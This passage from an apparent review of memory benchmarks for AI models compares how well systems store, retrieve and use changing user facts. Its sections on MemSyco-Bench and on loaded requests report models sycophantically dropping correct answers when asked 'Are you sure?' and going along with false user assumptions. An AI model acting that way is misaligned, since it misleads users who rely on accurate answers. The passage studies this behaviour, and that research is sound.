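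BEAM's other temporal questions, such as how much time passed between two events, did get harder as conversations grew. Scores ranged from 10.0% to 27.5% at 100,000 tokens and from 0% to 7.5% at 10 million. None of the four models could take in a conversation of 10 million tokens, so without a memory system they saw only the most recent part.

Newer scores are higher but hard to compare with the original ones. *SelfMem* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model decide what to store and reports an overall score of 0.454 at one million tokens, compared with about 0.34 for the best result in the original paper. *SelfMem* converts τ, the event-ordering score, to (τ + 1)/2, which turns 0.2 into 0.6. Event ordering makes up a tenth of the questions, so if the original paper used plain τ, the conversion alone could add about 0.04 to the overall score, or a third of the difference. *SelfMem* also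 used a newer model to answer and a different judge.

### Now, earlier, and how it changed

Few benchmarks ask about a past value of a fact that has since changed. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so systematically. It takes 635 facts about 20 invented users from an existing dataset and asks three questions about each: what is true now, what was true earlier, and how it has changed. The questions are repeated at up to eight checkpoints as the history grows, starting once the fact has appeared. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged separately over the two earliest checkpoints and the two latest. The first two systems read the whole history, and the others pass what they retrieve to GPT-4o mini.

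| System | Now | Earlier | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.0 → 39.7 | 59.6 → 47.1 | 31.5 → 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.8 → 32.7 | 66.2 → 44.2 | 49.0 → 6.7 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 69.7 → 45.4 | 67.6 → 50.9 | 33.0 → 13.4 |
| Mem-T | 58.9 → 40.4 | 59.8 → 47.3 | 47.2 → 19.8 |
| A-Mem | 55.3 → 42.0 | 47.7 → 39.3 | 15.6 → 10.9 |
| Mem0 | 50.1 → 31.5 | 37.5 → 29.7 | 9.6 → 8.2 |

At the latest checkpoints, nine of the thirteen systems tested did better on the earlier value than on the current one. A-Mem, Mem0 and MIRIX did worse on the earlier value. A-Mem and Mem0 both revise their records as new information arrives, so they may be losing old values, as happens when a system deletes "lives in Seattle". But their gaps are only two or three points, so this is a guess.

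Questions about how a fact changed were much harder, and Long and colleagues conclude that a system that gives the earlier and current values correctly can't necessarily track the change. Part of the difficulty is that such an answer must get at least two values right. If Gemini's late successes on current and earlier values were independent, it would get both right about 19% of the time, but it scored 11.0%. For Mem-T, the same calculation gives 19%, almost exactly its score.

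These results are far below those on LongMemEval. The models are weaker, but the questions also differ. A system can often answer a LongMemEval question by finding two dated events and comparing them, while for a question about change it has to find every value the fact has had, in order.

### The same question after more sessions

*MemTrace* also comes closest to testing the second sense of temporal consistency, because it repeats questions about the same fact as the history grows. All thirteen systems did worse at the later checkpoints. However, those checkpoints cover more facts, some of which have changed in the meantime, so the drop doesn't measure inconsistency alone. The main results are also averages, which don't show how many individual answers flipped.

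LoCoMo and LongMemEval hardly cover this. Each LongMemEval question comes once, after the last session, and LoCoMo's questions also come after the conversation ends. According to Long and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench do not test the same fact at different ages or with different types of question.

A proper test would ask Ruth's assistant in September where she lives, add some unrelated sessions about recipes and spreadsheets, and ask again in November. The wording of the answer could change. The answers to some questions, such as "How long have I lived in Portland?", should also change over time, but the assistant should base them on the same move date.

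Testers could also reword a question, asking "Where do I live?" and a week later "Which city am I in these days?" None of the benchmarks discussed so far is built around plain rewordings like this. STALE comes close by making direct, loaded and open requests about the same fact, and a model's scores can differ widely between them. But these requests call for different kinds of response, so a model that fails one may lack a skill rather than be inconsistent.

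### Two systems that both score 70%

An average score can't show whether a system gives consistent answers. Suppose two systems answer the same questions five times, with nothing relevant changing in between, and both score about 70% each time. One misses the same 30% of the questions every time, while the other has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, so it misses different ones.

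Let *p_i* be the chance that a system answers question *i* correctly. The average score is the mean of *p_i*, while the chance that two attempts at the same question are both right or both wrong is the mean of

*p_i*² + (1 − *p_i*)².

For the first system, every *p_i* is 1 or 0, so this is 100%. For the second, it is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%.

| | Same questions missed | Different questions missed |
|---|---|---|
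| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Two attempts both right or both wrong | 100% | 58% |
| Right all five times | 70% | 17% |
| Majority of five attempts right | 70% | 84% |

Ruth could learn to work with the first system. If it never remembers her address, she can state it herself. The second may get any fact wrong on a given day, including one it got right the day before. But it has more potential, because it evidently has access to every fact. Taking the most common answer from five runs would raise its score but not the first system's.

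In Chanhnourack's repeated runs, an early version of Archivist with Grok 4.6 as the reader got almost the same score twice, 471 and 470 out of 500, but 15 questions got a different verdict the second time. With Claude Opus 5, the scores were 479 and 475, and eight verdicts changed, six for the worse and two for the better. Some of these changes probably come from the judge, since marking the same answers again changed three verdicts.

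The changes of 2% to 3% are small, but they measure only the randomness of the model and the judge, because the history, wording and retrieved text were identical in both runs. Adding new sessions between the runs would give the retriever more records that could be mistaken for the right one, so more answers would probably change.

The same problem affects comparisons between systems. In the first runs, the two readers, Opus and Grok, scored 479 and 476, but 13 questions were right only with Opus and 10 only with Grok.

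### "Are you sure?"

A user can also pressure an assistant to change its answer without adding any information. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy, in assistants with memory. Its five tasks test whether a model can avoid treating a user's beliefs as factual evidence, apply a preference only where it is relevant, put evidence above a preference, use the latest preference, and personalize an answer when it should.

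One experiment prompted DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reconsider its answers by adding "Are you sure?" The table shows the model's average accuracy over the five tasks, calculated from the scores for each task, and the average drop in accuracy after the follow-up.

| What the model received | Average before | Drop in points | Share of the average lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogue | 67.7% | 26.9 | 40% |
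| A-Mem | 71.7% | 27.7 | 39% |
| Mem0 | 49.0% | 18.6 | 38% |
| LightMem | 36.6% | 9.9 | 27% |

Under pressure, LightMem's accuracy fell by far fewer points than A-Mem's, but it had far fewer right answers to lose. Three of the four set-ups lost about two fifths of their initial accuracy, so the model probably matters more here than the memory system. The worst result was on personalized answers with Mem0, where accuracy fell by 46.3 points to about 9%.

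Xiang and colleagues conclude that the request makes the model rely more on misleading or outdated memories. That may be so, but a simpler explanation also fits. Many models treat "Are you sure?" as a hint that they were wrong and change whatever they said. Counting how often the model abandoned an answer based on memory, and how often it switched to one, would help distinguish the two explanations.

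An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer when questioned. Users are more likely to ask when something looks wrong, so the question is slight evidence of an error. A sensible response to Ruth would be to recheck the record and reply, "Yes, you told me on 12 June that you had moved to Portland. Has that changed?"

Memory can also make answers to factual questions vary when no user applies pressure. Xiang and colleagues asked factual questions with and without a remembered belief that pointed to a wrong answer. In one example, the user recalls learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Adding such memories lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%. Two users with different histories could therefore get different answers to the same factual question.

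Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy by 31.6 points when memory conflicted with evidence and the model had the whole dialogue in its input. But across the set-ups tested, the same instruction lowered accuracy on personalized answers by 13 to 21 points, because the model also relied less on memories it should have used.

### What the assistant itself said

An assistant should also be consistent with its own advice. If it tells Ruth in September to have her tooth checked before buying dental insurance, and in November to buy the insurance first, she deserves an explanation. LoCoMo can't test this because its conversations are between two people. LongMemEval has 56 questions about things the assistant said in an earlier session, and Claude Opus 5 got all of them right in both of Chanhnourack's runs. Those questions test whether a system can repeat earlier advice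 when asked. A system could do that perfectly and still give Ruth the opposite advice in the next chat.

Most of these benchmarks would need a different method to test whether an assistant's advice stays consistent. Their histories are fixed in advance, and another model wrote the assistant's side, so the system under test has given no earlier advice to contradict. It would have to write its own replies throughout, so each system would have a different history, and testers would need to compare its later advice with those replies. They would also have to allow for good reasons to change. If the September advice was bad, repeating it in November would be consistent but harmful, and the assistant should say that it has changed its mind.

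## Whether the failure lies in storing, retrieving or answering

If Ruth's assistant recommends a Seattle dentist in September, it may have failed to store her move to Portland, stored the move but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved both cities and used the wrong one. Each fault needs a different repair, but any of them lowers a benchmark score by the same one mark.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, describe the problem as a chain of functions. From a dialogue *D*, a memory system extracts facts (*E*) and updates its store (*U*). For a question *q*, it retrieves records (*R*), and the reader answers from them (*A*):

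answer = *A*(*R*(*U*(*E*(*D*)), *q*), *q*).

An ordinary benchmark only compares the final answer with the answer key, so it can't show which of the four functions caused a wrong answer. A right answer can also mislead, because a reader given only Portland didn't have to choose between two cities.

### Tracing 100 questions

Testers can locate the fault by checking four things for each question:

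- Does the store hold the new fact?
- Did the retriever pass it to the reader?
- Did the outdated fact come with it?
- Which of the two did the answer use?

The table gives invented results for two systems on the same 100 questions, each about a fact that changed once.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| The store holds the new fact | 80 | 98 |
| The reader receives the new fact | 68 | 95 |
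| It receives only the new fact | 18 | 5 |
| It receives both facts | 50 | 90 |
| Right answers with only the new fact | 18 | 5 |
| Right answers with both facts | 38 | 51 |
| **Right answers in total** | **56** | **56** |

Both systems score 56%. The first failed to store 20 new facts, failed to retrieve another 12, and used the outdated fact 12 times. The second made only five errors before the reading stage and 39 during it. Its reader picked the newer fact in 51 of 90 cases, little better than chance.

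The counts also show how many right answers each repair would add. In the first system, a perfect retriever would give the reader 12 more new facts, and the reader would get about ten of them right if it handled them as well as the other 68 (12 × 56/68). Perfect storage would add 14 right answers (20 × 56/80). In the second system, perfect storage would add about one, while a reader that always chose the newer fact would add 39.

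Checking whether the new fact was stored can be difficult. If the store holds "recently moved" without a city, testers have to decide whether that counts as the new fact, and some commercial products don't let them list everything in the store. A failure at an early stage also keeps testers from seeing how the later stages would have performed. To find out, they can add the missing record by hand and ask the question again.

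### HaluMem: checking the store after each session

HaluMem tests extraction, updating and answering separately. Chen and colleagues invented 20 users and generated their chats from a timeline of events. This gave them a list of 14,948 facts that a system should store, including 3,122 updates. The Medium version has about 160,000 tokens per user, and the Long version adds irrelevant chats to reach a million. The testers check what the system has stored after each session. GPT-4o answers the questions from 20 retrieved records and also acts as the judge.

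The table shows percentages for Medium, then Long. MemOS, Supermemory and Memobase are memory products like Mem0 and Zep. Zep has no extraction score because its software doesn't let testers list what it stored from a session.

| System | Facts stored | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 → 81.9 | 62.1 → 65.3 | 67.2 → 64.4 |
| Zep | – | 47.3 → 37.4 | 55.5 → 50.2 |
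| Mem0, graph version | 43.3 → 2.2 | 24.5 → 1.5 | 54.7 → 32.4 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 → 53.0 | 16.4 → 17.0 | 54.1 → 53.8 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 → 3.2 | 25.5 → 1.5 | 53.0 → 28.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 → 6.2 | 5.2 → 4.1 | 35.3 → 33.6 |

On Medium, the answer scores of Zep and Supermemory differ by less than two points, but Zep made nearly three times as many updates correctly. The answer score hardly reflects this because only 180 of the 3,467 questions ask about facts that changed. Another 828 questions (24%) ask about things the user never mentioned, and a system with an empty store could get all of those right. That helps explain how Mem0 stored 3% of the facts on Long but answered 28% of the questions correctly.

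Nearly all the failed updates were omissions. On Medium, Mem0 missed 74.0% of updates and recorded something false for only 0.5%. The judge counts an update as omitted when the new fact is absent or incomplete, so even a model that read the stored memory perfectly would lack information it needed. Chen and colleagues attribute the omissions to extraction, since a system can't update a fact it never stored.

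Retrieval may also cause some of the failures. HaluMem checks an update against only the ten records most relevant to it, so a new fact that ranked eleventh would count as missing. It has no separate score for retrieval, so it distinguishes storage failures from answering failures better than from retrieval failures.

Storing more also has drawbacks. MemOS created about 72,000 records on Medium, nearly five for every fact on the list. The chats also contain false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. MemOS left out 45% of these on Medium and 29% on Long, while Memobase left out more than 80%, probably because it stored so little. Several of HaluMem's authors also developed MemOS, which came first in storage, updates and answers.

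A newer result suggests that better storage isn't enough. In *MemReader* (2026), a model stored 96.6% of the facts on Medium and made 94.6% of the updates correctly, but MemOS still gave the most correct answers. The paper suggests that the search method and the reader may explain the difference.

### Memora: penalizing outdated facts in the answer

Memora, a benchmark that Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) introduce in *From Recall to Forgetting*, examines the answer instead of the store. Each question has a checklist of current facts that the answer should include and outdated ones that it should leave out. If *P* is the share of the current facts included, *F* the share of the outdated facts left out, and λ the outdated facts' share of the whole checklist, the score is

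max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *F*)).

If the checklist for Ruth's home city lists Portland as current and Seattle as outdated, λ is 1/2. An answer that gives both as her home scores 0.5, although LongMemEval's judge might give it full marks. The penalty shrinks as the list of current facts grows, so an answer with ten current facts and one outdated one loses only 9%, even if the outdated fact is a medication dose.

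The benchmark tests how well assistants to ten invented users recall facts, reason from them and make recommendations over periods of a week, a month and three months. The facts relevant to a question changed an average of 2.7 times before it was asked in the one-week version and 14.8 times in the three-month version. The users are unusually talkative, with about 22 sessions a day.

Six memory systems, all with GPT-4o mini as the reader, averaged 147 points out of 300 for including current facts in the one-week version and lost 18 of those points for including outdated ones. In the three-month version, they averaged 103 and lost 29. The share of points lost to outdated facts therefore rose from about an eighth after a week to more than a quarter after three months.

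Models that read the history directly showed the opposite trend. When they answered without step-by-step reasoning, their average penalty fell from 33 points to 18 as the histories grew longer. Uddin and colleagues explain that the longer histories no longer fit in the models' input, so the models received less of everything, including the outdated facts. A low rate of outdated answers can therefore be a sign of poor recall.

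Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers, 25 for each task, from the memory system that did best on that task. In 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, the system had used an outdated preference, and in seven it had retrieved only some of the user's preferences. Incomplete retrieval explained 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors. But "incomplete retrieval" could include cases where the system never stored the facts, which only the first check in the procedure above would reveal.

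### Searching the original conversations

A system could avoid the losses from extraction by keeping the original messages and searching those. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with six systems that build "explicit memory", meaning summaries, extracted facts or linked notes.

The researchers used LongMemEval's S version and BEAM's 20 shortest conversations, and one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both built the records and answered the questions. For the first two columns of scores below, each memory system kept its own search method and, if it had one, its own prompt for the reader. For the third, the researchers bypassed the search and gave the reader the records from the messages containing the evidence, which is the oracle setting applied to a memory store. The last column gives the minutes of language-model time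 needed to build the store for one LongMemEval history.

| What the system searches | LongMemEval | BEAM | BEAM, right records supplied | Minutes to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original messages | 78.0% | 56.0% | 77.7% | 0 |
| The user's messages only | 72.0% | 55.9% | 73.3% | 0 |
| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 6 |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% | 55.0% | 88 |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% | 59.1% | 42 |
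| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% | 79.5% | 8 |
| A-Mem | 47.4% | 33.5% | 78.8% | 215 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% | 62.1% | 24 |

No memory system beat the best search of the original messages on either benchmark, but the search method matters a great deal. With an older embedding model that several of the memory systems use, searching all the messages scored only 63.2% on LongMemEval, slightly below LightMem. A comparison using only that model could have suggested that extraction helps.

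To make the comparison fairer, Zhou and colleagues gave every system the same prompt and tried eight search methods with eight limits on how much text the reader model received. Searching the original messages still gave better results overall. On LongMemEval's knowledge updates, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the best search of original messages got 64 of 72 questions right and the best memory system got 57, even though the search score was the highest of three and the memory score the highest of six. On BEAM's 40 update questions, the two scored about the same, at 46.2% and 43.8%.

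Memory systems did better at recognizing unanswerable questions. On LongMemEval, they also did better when the limit was only 200 tokens or the reader model was very small, which makes sense because an extracted fact is shorter than the message it came from.

The third column of scores helps separate storage failures from retrieval failures. When the reader was given the right A-Mem records, it scored nearly as well as with the original messages, so A-Mem had kept the information but often failed to find it. Mem0 seems to have lost information while writing its records. On BEAM's update questions, the reader scored 72.5% with either the right original messages or A-Mem's records, but 32.5% with Mem0's. Even with the original messages, the reader missed more than a quarter of the marks because of errors in its answers or in the marking.

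Mem0's losses depend partly on which model extracts the records. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt Mem0's store with GPT-4o mini, its ordinary BEAM score rose by 11.5 points but still didn't exceed the score with the original messages. The test is also less precise for systems that create records from long stretches of text. For HyperMem, "the right records" means every record it made from the whole session, so the reader also received irrelevant facts.

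These results are also limited because Zhou and colleagues tested several readers, including GPT-5 nano, but no leading model. Their main reader scored only 22.2% on LongMemEval when given up to 100,000 tokens of the history directly. A stronger reader might make better use of either kind of store.

Their work also casts doubt on BEAM's original scores for contradictions, which never exceeded 5.3%. The released marking code left the question out of the judge's instructions. With the question restored and a newer reader, the best systems scored 54% to 56%.

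Extracted facts can still be useful. They helped as extra search terms in Wu and colleagues' tests, where the reader still received the full record. Information can be lost when the extracted sentence replaces the original. Extraction can also save tokens over time. LightMem used about 114,000 tokens to build each store, then about 1,100 fewer tokens per question than searching all the messages. It would therefore start saving tokens after roughly 100 questions about the same history, though its answers would be 14 points less accurate.

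### Where a system decides what to forget

When a user asks a system to replace or delete a fact, the system has to work out which record they mean. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tested thirteen configurations of memory software on 385 difficult cases of this kind. A case passes if the top ten retrieved records contain every required phrase and no forbidden one, so the test doesn't use an answering model. Because the commands are explicit, the test doesn't cover whether a system notices that a fact has changed.

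Yang compared systems that use no language model with systems that use one when storing or changing a fact. The table shows the percentage of cases each system passed in four of the ten categories. Lethe is Yang's own software, and LangGraph and Letta are tools for building AI agents.

| System | Same identifier, spelled differently | Same name in another script | Two similar identifiers | Two facts in one record |
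|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe, no language model | 5 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| LangGraph, no language model | 5 | 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Letta, no language model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Mem, model used when storing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lethe, model used when changing | 92 | 100 | 79 | 78 |
| LangGraph, model used when changing | 100 | 100 | 79 | 85 |

Yang concludes that the problems a language model helps with depend on where in the system it is used. The evidence is good for using one when a fact changes. Adding a model at that point, with the rest of each system unchanged, raised Lethe's overall score from 63.4% to 91.7% and LangGraph's from 62.9% to 93.2%. The gains were smaller, at 12 and 18 points, on 77 cases written by outsiders.

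The evidence about storing is weaker, because Letta matched A-Mem in all four of these categories without using a language model. Both look for the record closest in meaning, which helps them match two spellings of one name but also makes them confuse case 12345 with case 123456.

The last column shows how replacing an outdated fact can also delete a true one. For example, one record might say that Ruth lives in Seattle and is allergic to penicillin. If the system replaces the whole record with "lives in Portland", it loses the allergy. Systems that could only replace whole records failed all 40 of these cases. When a language model rewrote the record instead, they still failed six to nine of the 40.

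Mem0 can use a language model to decide what to add, update or delete as facts arrive. With this feature on, its overall score fell from 68.3% to 43.6%, largely because it tended to link a new fact to the old one and keep both. The test counts keeping both as a failure, although a good reader could still pick the newer fact. Yang also ran Mem0 with DeepSeek-V3 instead of its default model, and about a quarter of the outputs needed repair before Mem0 could use them.

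Yang also ran six of the configurations on FactConsolidation's 6K and 32K lists, checking only whether the text of the answer appeared among the top ten records. It appeared for every single-hop question, but for 28% to 37% of multi-hop questions on the 6K list and 17% to 19% on the 32K list.

For the single-hop questions, ordinary search is good enough when the store keeps each sentence intact. So Mem0's score of 22% on the 32K list in Hu and colleagues' test must have come mostly from how it stored the text or how the reader model used it. Even when the search finds the new fact, the reader model still has to choose it over the old one, which Qwen2.5-7B often failed to do.

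For most multi-hop questions, the answering model would not have received the text containing the answer. A search for the place where person B's spouse died can find the spouse's name but miss the sentence about the death, because that sentence doesn't mention person B. The system has to search again using the spouse's name. If it searches only once, a better rule for choosing between old and new facts wouldn't help.

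### Settling conflicts when writing or when answering

When a new fact contradicts a stored one, a system can settle the conflict immediately or keep both facts and let the answering model settle it each time somebody asks. Settling it immediately risks deleting something true before anyone knows what the question will be. Keeping both facts preserves the evidence, but the model has to repeat the work for every question and could make a mistake each time.

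Suppose early and late decisions are each wrong 5% of the time, and 20 later questions depend on Ruth's home city. Both approaches then produce one wrong answer on average. A system that decides early has a 95% chance of getting all 20 right and a 5% chance of getting all 20 wrong. A system that decides late, if its errors are independent, has a 64% chance of giving at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95²⁰) but will rarely give more than three.

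Whether a permanent error is worse than an occasional one depends on whether anyone notices it. Ruth would immediately notice if the assistant recommended a dentist in Seattle, and a system that decides early could then correct its record once. A system that decides late would add her complaint to the store and have to choose again next month. But if the lost fact is her penicillin allergy, she may not find out until she needs the assistant to remember it, and in that case a permanent error is much worse.

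Late errors may not be independent either. The same misleading record can rank first every time, as LightMem's old Seattle entry did for requests that assumed the user still lived there. The system then repeats its mistake as reliably as if the mistake were stored in memory, and does the extra work each time.

When the user plainly states a single change, the evidence favours waiting until the question is asked to decide which fact is current, and using a strong model to read the sessions and answer. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 71 of LongMemEval's 72 update questions correctly using only a plain search of the sessions. Tests by Qin and Lu and the results for CUPMem suggest that deciding when the facts are stored works better if a fact changes many times or if nothing in the question points to the change. Neither comparison used a leading model as the reader, so the advantage might be smaller with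 a stronger one.

A system can get most of the benefit of both by deciding early but keeping the old record and the original messages, so it can correct a wrong decision later. For facts such as allergies, it should check the original messages before answering, even if the record looks settled.

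## What the failures show about whether an assistant's beliefs are connected

Ruth's assistant says "Portland" when she asks where she lives, then recommends a dentist in Seattle, so it is unclear whether the assistant believes she lives in Portland. "Belief" here means only information that guides what the assistant says and does. Chao and colleagues argue that an assistant needs one coherent picture of a user's changing life, and they read the scores on STALE as evidence that current systems lack one. But failures can have several causes, some of which have little to do with how an assistant's beliefs are connected.

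Belief integration is easiest to define by what it would produce. If one current view of Ruth's home governed everything that depends on it, her assistant would handle STALE's three kinds of request like this:

| Kind of request | What Ruth writes | Integrated | Not integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Where do I live? | Portland | Portland |
| Loaded request | How do I renew my Seattle parking permit? | Points out that she has moved | Explains the renewal |
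| Open request | Can you find me a dentist nearby? | A Portland dentist | A Seattle dentist |

Integration and accuracy are separate properties. If an assistant treated Seattle as Ruth's home in all three replies, its beliefs would be integrated but wrong. An assistant could also get all three replies right from separate records that happen to agree, and nobody would notice they were separate until Ruth moved again and only one record changed.

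### Lewis's map of Princeton

Philosophers have long discussed people whose beliefs are not integrated. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) describes how such a person might behave. If asked which way is north, he points at right angles to the street when he is walking along it, but along the track when he is on the train. Each belief guides him in its own setting, and he doesn't use all three in any one setting. Lewis eventually considered the three beliefs together and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

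Beliefs like these are fragmented, meaning that different situations call up different stored information. Robert Stalnaker held in 1984 that a person can be in several belief states at once and believes whatever at least one of them entails. By that rule, Ruth's assistant believes both that she lives in Portland and that she lives in Seattle. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, reject the rule as too simple. They would ascribe a belief only if someone shows enough of the behaviour that people normally associate with it. On their view, an assistant that acts on Portland only when asked directly is a borderline case of believing that Ruth lives there.

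Elga and Rayo describe a fragmented mind using an "access table", which lists situations and the information available in each. Their character Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. We can't predict both reactions by saying only that he knows her name or that he doesn't.

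In another of their examples, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but describes a fat, beardless face to a sketch artist. A second witness with the opposite habits would be equally confused but would behave differently, so knowing that a witness is confused is not enough to predict what she will do. Similarly, knowing that the assistant has contradictory records about Ruth is not enough to predict which requests will go wrong.

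Egan also distinguishes not knowing something from failing to use what one knows. When a power cut turned off the television, a friend of his went upstairs to check email on the computer, despite knowing that computers need electricity. A test that looked only at the trip upstairs would have scored this as the same failure as that of someone who didn't know this.

### A retriever as an access table

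One objection is that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Elga and Rayo deliberately do not say what mechanism produces an access table, and they accept that a table with too many narrowly defined situations would merely list reactions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than a rival theory but still calls it a crude simplification.

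The objection is weaker for memory software because testers can inspect part of the mechanism. Similarity search can retrieve different records when a question is worded differently, so its mapping from wordings to records is almost literally an access table.

LightMem shows the effect in Chao and colleagues' Seattle–Austin case. It passed the direct question and failed the loaded request. For the open request, none of the 20 retrieved records contained the new evidence about Austin, although the move was in the store throughout. The assistant as a whole had the information and failed to use it, but on the open request the reader never received it.

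When a model reads the full history, no retriever divides its information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts fragmentation with an account in which a thinker is limited by how it processes representations. Failures with the full history seem to fit the processing account better, since the model has all the text but doesn't process it sufficiently.

### Recording what depends on what

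The classical way to keep beliefs connected is to store the reasons for them. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program called a truth maintenance system. Each belief has one or more reasons, and each reason lists other beliefs that must hold and any that must not. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons is satisfied and "out" otherwise. When a belief changes, the program finds the beliefs that depend on it and rechecks their reasons.

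Applied to Ruth, it might work like this:

| Belief | Reason | March | After the June session |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lives in Seattle | She said so, and there is no later address | In | Out |
| She lives in Portland | She said so, and there is no later address | Out | In |
| Search for dentists in Seattle | She lives in Seattle | In | Out |
| She is on Pacific time | She lives in Seattle, or she lives in Portland | In | In |

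The program marks the dentist search "out" although nobody mentioned dentists in June. It keeps Ruth's time zone "in" because Portland supplies another reason for it. The program stores the "out" beliefs, so if Ruth moved back, it could restore them without deriving them again.

Following existing links takes fairly little work, because the program checks only what the change could affect. Finding the links takes much more. In Doyle's design, a reasoning program supplied a reason with each conclusion it drew. Users don't list what their statements depend on. Someone who mentions cycling to work, for example, doesn't add that this depends on being physically able to cycle, still having the bicycle and keeping the same job.

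A system could ask a model about every pair of facts. For *N* facts there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. HaluMem's invented users have about 750 facts each, or about 281,000 pairs per user. Checking every pair would cost about $28 per user at a hundredth of a cent per check, and would still miss cases where two facts together affect a third. Checking every group of three would take about 70 million calls per user.

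Practical systems such as CUPMem therefore check only some of the possible consequences of a change, so they can miss others. It would be unreasonable to expect an assistant to trace them all, and it is fairer to judge it on whether it makes the connections the current request needs.

### The argument from inconsistent answers

The case against integration can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

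1. The system had evidence that the old fact was outdated.
2. An integrated believer with that evidence would treat the fact alike however anyone asked.
3. The system's answers differ with the kind of request.
4. Therefore, no single current view governed its answers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true of the same system and the same facts. Each of them is open to doubt.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole assistant, the premise is true as long as the evidence is in the store. If the system is only the reader, the premise is false for the roughly one-third of open requests where LightMem didn't retrieve the new evidence. A wrong answer to one of those requests doesn't show how the reader connects what it reads.

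The later evidence must also show that the fact has changed. In one STALE scenario, a user wants to keep coastal damp from coming through the window seals when the October frost arrives. Later, the user mentions sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering system for agave and ocotillo, desert plants that suggest a move. When asked what to prioritize around the house, LightMem retrieved both records, ranked the old one first and the new one fourth, and recommended sealing the windows. That looks like a real failure. But the bark scorpion in a Portland resident's boot is much weaker evidence of a move, and a model could lose marks for rightly doubting that the user moved.

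The histories are artificial too. STALE takes its unrelated chats from LongMemEval, so they aren't about the same invented person. Chao and colleagues filtered out chats that would contradict or continue the story, and they acknowledge that this is less realistic than a fully personal history. A real user who had moved to the desert would probably drop more than one hint over several months. Auditors also found wrong answers in LoCoMo's answer key, and such errors can make a consistent system look inconsistent.

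### Going along with a false assumption

The second premise is less reliable for loaded requests, because a model can go along with an assumption without believing it. A travel agent who knows a client has broken a leg may still book the skiing holiday the client asks for. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model may write a cycling plan because a user asked for one.

Chao and colleagues' case of the user whose night shifts leave only one free evening a week suggests this. When a loaded request asked for two meet-ups, LightMem's answer mentioned the shifts but still went along with the request, and it failed. When the user openly asked whether to commit to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday evening, the answer advised against it and passed. The information was available both times. Sun and He's experiment also supports this, since GPT-5.5 could identify the outdated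 assumption behind every loaded request when they told it to look for one.

Testers could use a follow-up question to distinguish compliance from a failure to connect facts. After the assistant explains how to renew the Seattle permit, they could ask where Ruth lives. If it says Portland, it had the current fact available and went along with her assumption. They could also measure how often the model accepts assumptions that the same message contradicts, which would show how much of the failure has nothing to do with memory. STALE includes neither check.

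Open requests contain no false assumption for the assistant to go along with, so failures on them are better evidence about whether its beliefs are connected. However, STALE's judge marked as wrong about a sixth of the open answers that people accepted, so the last column of the table gives scores roughly corrected for this.

| Model and type of change | Direct question | Open request | Open request, corrected |
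|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | 92% | 71% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, spreading | 69% | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, same attribute | 76% | 39% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, spreading | 42% | 23% | 28% |

The correction comes from a small sample of answers by Gemini and GPT-5.4, so it is less reliable for Qwen. If it is roughly right, most of Gemini's gap between answering directly and giving advice disappears, but Qwen's gap remains large.

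Direct questions are also easier in one respect. "Does the user still commute by bike?" names the fact to check, and the word "still" suggests that it may have changed. Open requests lack these cues, but some answers to them may pass by luck. A model might recommend a taxi to an important meeting without connecting the leg injury to the bicycle. Such luck could be one reason a few memory systems, such as LiCoMemory, scored higher on open requests than on direct questions.

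The premise also sets a high standard that Lewis and Egan's friend would both fail to meet, so the conclusion would put an assistant in the same position as most people. Ruth cares about how often the assistant fails and what problems that causes her.

### Reading one long text

Gemini's scores come from a test in which the model received the whole history with each question. The researchers sent each of the three requests separately, so nothing carried over between requests or sessions. The scores therefore measure how well Gemini reads one long text, not what a product with persistent memory would retain.

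Tanguturi (2026) makes this objection to LongMemEval and BEAM in *ATANT v1.1*. He argues that LongMemEval's knowledge updates test only whether a model prefers the later of two facts in one prompt. He wants tests in which the state survives after the program stops, a different model can read it, and the old value remains available as history.

His company promotes ATANT, a rival test, and he goes too far in giving both benchmarks zero out of seven on the properties he considers essential. Testers can feed the sessions to a memory system one at a time, and BEAM's longest conversations are five times as long as the two-million-token window he says would be enough to do well on the test.

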